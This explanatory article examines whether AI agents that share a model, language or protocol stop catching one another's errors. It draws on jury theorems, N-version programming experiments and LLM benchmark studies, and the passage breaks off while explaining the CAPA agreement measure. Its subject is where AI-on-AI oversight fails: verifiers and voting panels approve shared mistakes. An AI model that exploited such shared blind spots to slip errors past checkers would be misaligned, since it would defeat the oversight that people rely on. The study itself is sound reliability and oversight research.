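# Do AI agents that share a language or a model stop catching each other's errors?

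## What agents can share, and why shared errors escape checks

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI programs work on a task together. Many of these systems rely on some agents to check others by voting, reviewing or debating. These checks catch mistakes only to the extent that the agents make different ones, and agents that share a model, a language or a communication channel may make the same mistakes.

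For example, one agent reads a technical specification and writes down the order in which a program should read the bytes of a cryptographic key. Two more agents read the specification, check the answer and approve it, but all three have the order backwards. Anyone who reads the record later sees an answer with two approvals and no sign of the error.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a security review of wolfSSL, an encryption library, in which three agents separately read the same specification text and all adopted the same wrong byte order. A fourth agent found the mistake, but it both ran on a stronger model and started without the earlier context, so the case can't show which difference mattered. The project's agents also unanimously rejected a real bug in another library, lcms2, because they estimated that an attacker would need a 174-megabyte file to trigger it. An agent with a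 different assignment later found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger.

### What two agents can have in common

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often in pursuit of a set goal. Most current agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Software around the model supplies tools and memory. A model family is a set of models from one developer or one base model that share much of their training data, design or weights (the numbers a network learns in training). A team of agents is homogeneous if they all run on the same model and heterogeneous if they run on different models.

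Agents can share four things. The most superficial is a message protocol, an agreed format such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or Agent2Agent (A2A). A protocol specifies where the task and the result go in a message, but not how each agent reasons. Agents can also share a working language, the language in which they reason and write. At a deeper level, they can share internal representations, the numbers that stand for an input while a model processes it. Two models may have similar representations, and some systems pass these numbers directly between agents instead of text. Finally, agents can share the model itself, in which case they also share every gap in what it learned.

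Agents can share one of these without sharing the others. For example, two copies of one model can work in different languages, and two unrelated models can exchange messages in the same protocol. An experiment that changes several of them at once will not show which one affected the errors.

Agents can make the same error because they share a base model or because they see each other's answers before giving their own. Reid and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented examples. In one, five fraud-detection agents, all variants of the same base model, misread a linguistic pattern that fraudsters have begun to use and pass the transactions as legitimate. They don't need to communicate to make this error. In the other, a panel of agents plans a product launch. One argues early for social media, the rest agree, and the plan leaves out the channels that would have suited the market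 best. This is conformity, the counterpart of groupthink in human committees. Hiding the agents' answers from one another would help the launch panel but not the fraud detectors.

### The arithmetic of a vote

The mathematical case for using many checkers goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that, for a choice between a right and a wrong answer, the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards certainty as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), just as a coin biased towards heads is more likely to land mostly heads the more often it is tossed. If each voter is more likely to be wrong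 than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

Suppose three checkers each get 10% of cases wrong, independently. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

So the vote cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each checker's errors come from a common cause, say a misleading sentence in the source that they all read. In 5% of cases the cause strikes and all three are wrong. In the other 95% they err independently, at a rate q that keeps each one's total at 10%. That requires 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q is about 0.0526. The majority is then wrong with probability

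0.05 + 0.95 × (3q² × (1 − q) + q³) ≈ 0.05 + 0.0076 ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. No checker has become worse at its job, yet the vote lets through twice as many errors.

Adding checkers does little to reduce the group's errors when they have a common cause. The majority verdict of nine independent checkers would be wrong in about 0.09% of cases, but with the common cause the figure stays at 5%. Unanimous verdicts also become less reliable. When three independent checkers all agree on a yes-or-no question, they are wrong about once in 730 times. With the common cause, they are wrong 5.8% of the time, which is no better than an ordinary majority.

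This can happen even when voters don't talk to each other, because they share evidence and things that shape how they read it, such as a language, a set of concepts and a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume that votes are statistically independent just because they don't influence one another. Later versions of the theorem allow for such common causes. In one, the majority's reliability still rises with the size of the group but levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In the example above, that limit is 95%.

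Hansen and Salamon proved a result like Condorcet's for neural networks in 1990. If the networks err independently and are wrong less than half the time on an input, the expected error on it can fall to zero as their number grows. These assumptions rarely hold in practice, according to *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble*. They also fail for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

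*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed in the first round. On three medical tests, between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong, and on the hardest test 79% were. An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 such answers. Retrieved documents that contradicted the answer overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers on the three medical tests, but also 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Most of the shared errors therefore survived both checks.

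### How many independent agents a group is worth

A common cause that strikes everyone at once is a simple model. Real groups have errors that overlap to varying degrees, and statisticians sum up the overlap as an effective number of independent agents. Let r be the average error correlation between pairs of agents. It is 0 when their mistakes coincide no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always coincide. For n agents the effective number is

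n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. Each agent scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and p is the chance of a wrong answer. A single score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the average of n scores is the sum of n such variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². Each covariance equals r × p(1 − p), so the variance of the average simplifies to p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average over m independent agents would have variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting these two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

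Ten agents therefore count as 10/2.8, or about 3.6, when r is 0.2, and as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, when r is 0.8. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many agents join, so the limit is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Kohli takes the formula from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten language-model judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

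The effective number of agents measures how steady an average is, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that it is a direct ratio of variances only if the agents' errors vary equally. A model in *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows why the number does not predict majority accuracy. With probability r all agents copy a single verdict, and otherwise they vote independently, so every pair has correlation r. If r is 0.2 and each agent is wrong 10% of the time, the majority's error rate approaches 2% as the number of agents grows, because independent votes almost always produce a correct majority but a copied verdict is still wrong 10% of the time. The effective number approaches 5, yet five independent agents would produce a wrong majority only 0.9% of the time.

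It matters which judges share errors, as well as how much their errors overlap on average. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. A low average r is therefore somewhat reassuring about a team, but it doesn't guarantee that the team's majority is reliable.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measure a group of agents by how many "effective channels" of information it has. Two agents supply two channels if they reason differently, but only one if they reason in nearly the same way. In their model, each new channel has a chance α of uncovering something the group lacked, so after K channels at most a fraction (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty remains. If α is 0.3, at most 70% remains after one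 channel, even if sixteen copies of an agent supply that channel, and at most 49% remains after two. In experiments on seven benchmarks, two diverse agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and "diverse" covers differences in prompts and tools as well as models.

### What a checker misses

In a vote, all agents have the same role, but in many systems one agent writes answers and another checks them. The checker's overall accuracy is then a poor guide to its usefulness. If the writer produces 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, a checker that approves every answer is right 90% of the time but catches none of the errors.

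One less extreme checker approves all 900 good answers and 50 of the 100 bad ones, so it is 95% accurate. Another wrongly rejects 90 good answers but approves only 10 bad ones, so it is 90% accurate but lets through a fifth as many errors. The measure that matters is the chance that a checker misses an error, given that the author made it. Multiplying that chance by the author's error rate gives the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved.

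In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this conditional chance the false positive rate. They also define "verifier gain" as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all the author's original answers that are correct. It estimates the improvement if the author keeps trying until the checker approves. In the example above, the 95%-accurate checker has a gain of 4.7 percentage points. The 90%-accurate checker has a larger gain, 8.8 points, but rejects more work.

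Error correlation feeds directly into this chance. Suppose that the checker solves the problem itself and compares results, and that author and checker are each wrong with probability p. From the definition of correlation, both are wrong with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the chance that the checker is wrong when the author is:

p + r(1 − p)

If each agent is wrong in 10% of cases, the chance that one agent's error gets past the other is 10% when their errors are independent, 28% when the correlation between their errors is 0.2, and 82% when it is 0.8. The checker's overall accuracy is 90% in all three cases. On questions with many possible answers, the chance of missing an error will be somewhat lower, because two agents can give different wrong answers and their disagreement shows that there is an error.

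Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found the pattern we would expect from this arithmetic. Models that solved problems better were also more accurate checkers overall. But they were more likely to approve a wrong answer from themselves or another model in their family, and slightly less likely to approve one from a different family. Shared blind spots may not fully explain why self-checking gained so little. Many strong models already check their work while solving, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this leaves little for another check to find.

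A checker can accept a wrong answer because it shares the error or because seeing the answer sways it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by having six models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. Models judging their own answers in a fresh session accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. Every model then judged the wrong answers of all six, without knowing which model had written them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had produced it, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how plausible each model's mistakes were.

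When Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the question again, it made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of the known-wrong cases, so most of the errors did not depend on seeing the answer. Changing the question helped more. When the model instead had to measure one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, without knowing which was which, false acceptance was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that judged independently of the answer. These were fairly small models on a hard kind of question, so the rates may not hold for stronger systems or for text.

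Oversight, the checking of AI systems' work by people or other AI systems, is difficult because agreement looks the same whether or not it is justified. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that in teams where a language model does the verifying, agreement among debaters and approval by a judge can both rise without the answers becoming more correct, because the participants share training data and systematic blind spots.

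### The price of difference

If shared errors are the trouble, the obvious remedy is to make agents differ. A result about averages puts a limit on how far that goes. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, proved in 1995 that for any group of predictors that outputs an average,

squared error of the group = average squared error of the members − average squared disagreement

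where disagreement is each member's distance from the group's average. They called the last term the ambiguity, and the equation is now known as the ambiguity decomposition. It takes only a little algebra. Each member's error is the group's error plus the member's own deviation from the group. Square that and average over the members, and the cross terms vanish because the deviations sum to zero. What is left says that the members' average squared error equals the group's squared error plus the disagreement.

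Suppose the true value is 10 and one agent estimates 12. The gain from a second agent depends on where its estimate falls:

| Second agent's estimate | Average squared error of the two | Average squared disagreement | Squared error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 34 | 25 | 9 |

Adding a copy of the first agent does not reduce error because, as Krogh and Vedelsby put it, a million identical networks hold no more information than one. A partner that is somewhat less accurate but errs in the opposite direction removes nearly all the error. The most erratic partner disagrees most with the first agent, but the pair does worse than the first agent alone. The group's squared error can never exceed the average of its members' squared errors, but it can easily exceed that of its best member. A partner that errs differently therefore helps only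 if it is also accurate enough.

Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 examples, holding out a different 40 from each to make the networks differ. The group's error was the same as when each network trained on all 200, so the added disagreement roughly offset the effect of losing training data. In other set-ups, holding out examples raised or lowered the error.

The decomposition holds for squared error when numbers are averaged. Majority votes on right-or-wrong answers have no equally simple equation, but they face a similar trade-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding members who are less competent than the existing ones can make a group less reliable. On one of Kohli's datasets, the nine-model panel scored 77.7%, while its best member alone scored 84.2%. Hossain and colleagues' bank of eleven strong and weak judges had a higher effective number than their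 three strongest commercial models, but it was less accurate on one benchmark, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

Disagreement is useful in practice because anyone can measure it without knowing the right answers. If predictors disagree strongly, their average squared error must be large. But as Krogh and Vedelsby point out, predictors that agree may all be wrong, as the three readers of the wolfSSL specification were.

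This arithmetic doesn't determine the value of r for a real team, or what raises it. Agents may share a protocol, a language, an internal code or a model. For each, the question is whether sharing it makes the next agent more likely to miss a mistake the first has made, and whether it still does so when neither has seen the other's answer.

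## Programs written separately from one specification

Software engineers faced this question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs run on every input, and the system acts on the output that most of them produce. Engineers have used two-program versions in aircraft and railways. Around Gothenburg, Sweden, for example, railway signals turned red whenever two separately written programs disagreed.

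Programmers who work separately from one specification share no model and cannot communicate with each other. If their programs still fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance, the cause must be the specification, the task or habits the programmers share.

### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written separately from one specification fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. To decide whether to launch an interceptor, each program took in radar data as points on a plane and checked 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss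 the project with each other. The specification was unusually clear because Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. For each input, a program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

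Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst was right on 99% of inputs, and on average a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs.

How often independent programs would fail together follows from their separate failure rates, p₁ to p₂₇. The chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

If the 27 programs fail independently, the chance that only program i fails is P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that program i fails and P₀ is the chance that none do. Summing this over all the programs gives P₁, the chance of exactly one failure, so the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this should happen on 127 of the million inputs. It happened on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. Eight programs failed at once on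 two of those inputs.

Some pairs were far more alike in their failures than that total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have had about 323 × 936 / 1,000,000 = 0.3 in common. The Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed, though the two programmers studied at opposite ends of the country.

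### Why people who never spoke failed together

One of the shared faults concerned checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees at either outer point and 180 degrees at the middle one. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The same mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed whenever the second did.

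Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification required them to compare the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the programs' limited precision. Knight and Leveson blamed this fault on a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the missing angle on a poor grasp of geometry. They believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification.

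Programs could also fail on the same inputs without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found cases where apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures, because certain special inputs were hard to handle in several parts of the solution. When a questionnaire asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly alike. Eckhardt and Lee had shown in 1985 that even programs developed in complete isolation will have correlated failures if some inputs are harder than others.

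About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, but the shared portion of the programmers' original mistakes may have been smaller. Knight and Leveson point out that testing may catch unusual slips more easily, so the faults that remain are disproportionately the shared ones. The same would apply to any system that screens its members before letting them vote. Screening improves each member, but it may leave behind shared errors that a vote can't remove.

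### The dispute

Avizienis and his former students at UCLA objected to the experiment for years. They called the student programmers' process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous version of the method would have removed most of the shared faults before the programs entered service. They also had a rival result from six UCLA teams that had written flight-control software in six programming languages. The 82 faults those teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

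In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a vote compares outputs and different faults can make the same output wrong. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were statistically independent. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. In response to the criticism that the participants were casual students, Knight and Leveson noted that one Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet that person's program still had failures that correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none.

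The best evidence in the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The programs' developers had used a method close to UCLA's. Better discipline may well reduce shared faults, but no one in the dispute had an experiment in which it eliminated them.

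Knight and Leveson claimed that N-version programming might be less reliable than predicted by models that assume independence, not that it was useless. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several ordinary programs in parallel are more reliable than one excellent program, and cheaper in the long run where failures are costly.

The 1986 data give Hatton some support. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that the average program failed 698 times in a million, while the average majority vote of three failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had the same individual failure rates but their failures were uncorrelated, the trios would have failed about once in a million. Correlation therefore removed most of the trios' theoretical advantage, but they were still much more reliable than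 a program picked at random.

The trios were not always more reliable than the best single program, since six programs had no failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An engineer can therefore learn little from the average gain about the particular three programs that will fly the aircraft.

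Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the 1986 data by removing the worst programs one at a time. The improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after fifteen. In the NASA data, which covered six simulated operating conditions, the improvement ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold and was smallest where the single programs were most reliable. More reliable programs can increase or reduce the benefit of voting, and it is hard to predict which.

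### Language models in place of programmers

N-version programming was too expensive for all but a few specialised uses. Language models can write extra versions cheaply, so whether those versions fail independently has become a practical question again. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They used three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, for a total of about 200,000 programs.

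The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, and did not include the largest frontier systems. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, and discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Contest problems favour independent errors because they are short and precise, so models have little chance to misread them in the same way.

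To measure overlap, they compared programs two at a time. Suppose program i fails F_i of T tests and program j fails F_j. If the failures are independent, program j should fail the same fraction of program i's failed tests as it does of all tests, namely F_j / T. The expected number of shared failures is therefore

E = F_i × F_j / T

With 30 tests, of which one program fails 6 and the other 5, we would expect 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 shared failure. If they actually share 4, the excess is 3. To judge whether luck could explain it, Nogueira and colleagues divide the excess by its standard deviation under independence, the square root of

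F_i × F_j × (T − F_i) × (T − F_j) / (T² × (T − 1))

Here that is the square root of 0.69, or 0.83, so the pair scores 3 / 0.83 = 3.6. A score of zero would mean the programs share as many failures as chance predicts, and a negative score would mean they tend to fail different tests. The formula accounts for each program's own number of failures, so two programs don't score highly just because they both fail often.

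The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04. On a typical problem, about two-thirds of the pairs overlapped more than chance could plausibly explain.

### Model, programming language and prompt

This overlap reduces the benefit of a majority vote. Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as the chance of passing every test for a problem. A single program averaged 0.88, and a majority vote of five averaged 0.91. That gain was 0.44 of what they estimated for five programs that failed independently, which implies that independent failures would have raised reliability to roughly 0.95. With three programs the fraction was 0.43, so adding two more barely brought the group closer to independence.

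The results for five versions depend on what the versions have in common:

| Factor | Gain captured when all five share it | Gain captured when they differ | Reliability when all five share it | Reliability when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Using one model for all five versions nearly halves the gain from voting. Using one programming language reduces the gain by about a third as much, and using one prompt barely reduces it. The "differ" column includes any group with at least two models, languages or prompts, even one with four programs from one model and one from another. For each of the twelve models, groups of three captured more of the gain when the other two programs came from other models than when all three came from that model.

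The overlap scores show a similar order. Two programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher on average than two from different models, while the difference between same-prompt and different-prompt pairs was 0.03. Asking for an unconventional solution did not lead to unusual failures. The effect of language fell in between. Two Python programs averaged 2.34, and a Python program paired with a Java one averaged 1.88.

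The combination of models also matters a good deal. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score, 0.80, and groups of five drawn from these two models achieved 69% of the available gain. Pairs of weak models had overlap scores as high as 2.40. With one weak pair, Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, voting among five versions made the result worse.

The reliability columns seem to contradict this, since single-model groups have the highest figure in the table, 0.94. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to the initial screening. More of a strong model's programs pass, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of programs that pass. If a strong model has 60 passing programs for a problem and a weak one has 20, the strong model's programs can form about 5.5 million groups of five and the weak model's about 15,500. The average for single-model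 groups therefore mostly reflects strong models, while mixed groups include more programs from weak models.

This explanation is sensible, but the paper doesn't show how much of the difference it accounts for. Comparing same-model and mixed groups whose members were equally reliable would show that. The absolute figures are also a little puzzling, because the paper's counts imply that only about 68% of surviving programs passed every test, while average reliability was 0.88. Averaging problem by problem may explain some of this gap. The fraction of the gain captured is a better guide than the absolute figures to what diversity contributes.

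However, it is a poor guide to which system to use. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and no combination beat it. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Anyone who can identify the best model in advance would do better to use it alone, at least on these problems.

### Hard inputs and hidden common causes

Nogueira and colleagues separately examined edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The average overlap score was 3.39 on these, compared with 2.04 on the ordinary tests. Part of this difference arises because the score can go higher when there are more tests. Its maximum, reached when two programs have identical failures, is √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. That is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the 21 or so edge cases. Dividing by the maximum converts the score to an ordinary correlation, which rises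 only from about 0.68 to 0.77. The conversion is rough because the number of edge cases varied between problems.

The effect of sharing a model grew more clearly. The difference between same-model and different-model pairs rose from 0.36 to 0.78, more than the longer list of tests would explain, and reached 1.47 for GPT-OSS. Strong models shared fewer failures with other models, but programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second attempt by that model is a weak check on the inputs where a check would be most valuable.

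Test results can also make programs look more different than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most contained the same underlying mistake. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions, although the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. Half of the 34 programs came from two models.

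On another problem, many programs used a slow step-by-step method where a direct calculation would do, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. The task therefore did not make the fault inevitable, but some models made it habitually.

### Does a different programming language help?

The case for mixing programming languages is that a mistake that is easy to make in one may be hard to make in another. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision*, checked this with thousands of programs submitted to an online programming site. The programs were written in C, C++ or Pascal to solve three small mathematical problems, and the analysis used only each author's first attempt. To imitate the effect of testing, they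 removed the least reliable programs step by step and recalculated how well pairs performed.

When the average program failed on more than about 3% of inputs, the two programs in a pair failed almost independently, and the choice of language made no difference. Once the average failure rate dropped below about 1%, their failures began to coincide. A pair was then typically 10 to 100 times as reliable as a single program, far less than if the failures had been independent. In this range, pairing Pascal with C or C++ almost always worked at least as well as other pairings. On one problem, this was because mistakes in "for" loops were common in C and C++ but rare in Pascal.

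Van der Meulen and Revilla considered the evidence too weak for a definite conclusion, particularly because few Pascal programs remained at the lowest failure rates. It fits the results for language models, though, where mixing programming languages also helped a little. A new programming language can prevent slips that depend on its syntax. It can't teach the author the geometry that a problem requires. (The natural language in which a model reasons is a different possible source of variety.)

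### Coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents, which can run and correct their own code. They used five agent systems with 23 models between them, including versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, and had each model write one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

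More than half of these, 27 programs, never failed, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex. Among the rest, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, far more than the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Shape of Code recalculated the results for each language and got slightly different counts but the same pattern, with no significant difference between the three languages.

One mistake in geometry accounts for most of the overlap. Two of the launch conditions require a program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them. If the given radius were 6, a faulty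 program would wrongly report that the points don't fit.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from a hard part rather than an ambiguous one, since the specification is clear there and the programs solve a different problem. Ron and colleagues also found an ambiguity in how to measure certain angles, but it affected fewer programs.

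The same mistake appeared across languages and agent systems. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. The paper's counts imply that 40 of the 64 pairs in the same language (about 63%) did too. The results were similar by agent system, with identical failures in 55% of pairs from different systems and 65% of pairs from the same system.

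This looks less favourable to mixing models than Nogueira and colleagues' results, but the experiments measured different things. Most of the agent systems ran several models, so two programs from the same system often came from different models. Ron and colleagues also used only one specification, and a single widespread mistake dominated the results. Across 224 problems, failures were more correlated between programs that shared a model than between programs that shared a programming language. Mixing models or languages may not help much on a problem with one tempting wrong answer.

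Voting still helped somewhat. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The share with no failures rose more modestly, from 56% of programs to 68% of groups. No group failed more than 419 times, which is also the number of inputs on which programs failed together within each of the three languages. Voting removed most of the faults found in only one program, but it could not remove the circle mistake from any group in which two of the three programs had made it.

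## Hundreds of language models answering the same questions

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and some organisers publish every model's answer to every question. Researchers can use these records to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with hundreds of models in place of 27 programs. The models answer separately, so conformity can't explain the errors they share.

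### Choosing the same wrong answer

For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used the records of two public leaderboards. The company Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Both sets of questions are multiple choice and span many academic subjects. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

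Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. HELM's questions have four options, so models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. On average, they agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts the chance rate at 12.7%, but the models agreed 42.3% of the time on average. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

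A checker that solves each question itself would therefore notice a mismatch in only 40% of the HELM cases where both models err.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one extends the other's line to read images as well. But Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, which happened on more than a fifth of all the questions. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between these two models, so a buyer could have paired them for variety and got almost none.

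### Developer, architecture and accuracy

To find out what makes a pair agree, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement while the other features stay fixed. Their coefficients give these predictions for how often two models choose the same wrong answer:

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different developers | 40% | 60% |
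| Average accuracy, same developer | 46% | 62% |
| Average accuracy, same developer and architecture | 54% | no data |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy, different developers | 45% | 74% |

On HELM, where many models are proprietary, accuracy matters far more than the developer. On Hugging Face, where most are open, a shared developer and architecture together matter more than one standard deviation of accuracy. On both, more accurate models from different developers make more similar mistakes. The equation explains 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so a buyer can't use these features to predict very precisely which two models will fail together.

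Newer models also show a small family effect. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of benchmarks, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing models from different families therefore reduces the overlap in errors only slightly. By the effective-number formula, all 15 models are equivalent to about two independent ones on the mixture.

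Such overlap could leave some job applicants without any interviews. Kim and colleagues used the résumé task to simulate 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor fits. In a second simulation, in which each firm could hire one person, the firms together hired the most suitable applicants when they used the latest models. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their accuracy outweighed the lack of variety.

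### CAPA: agreement beyond chance

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure of agreement between models that covers both right and wrong answers and adjusts for each model's accuracy. CAPA extends error consistency, an older measure that counts how often two models are both right or both wrong. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model was.

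CAPA uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the options of a multiple-choice question. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, O.
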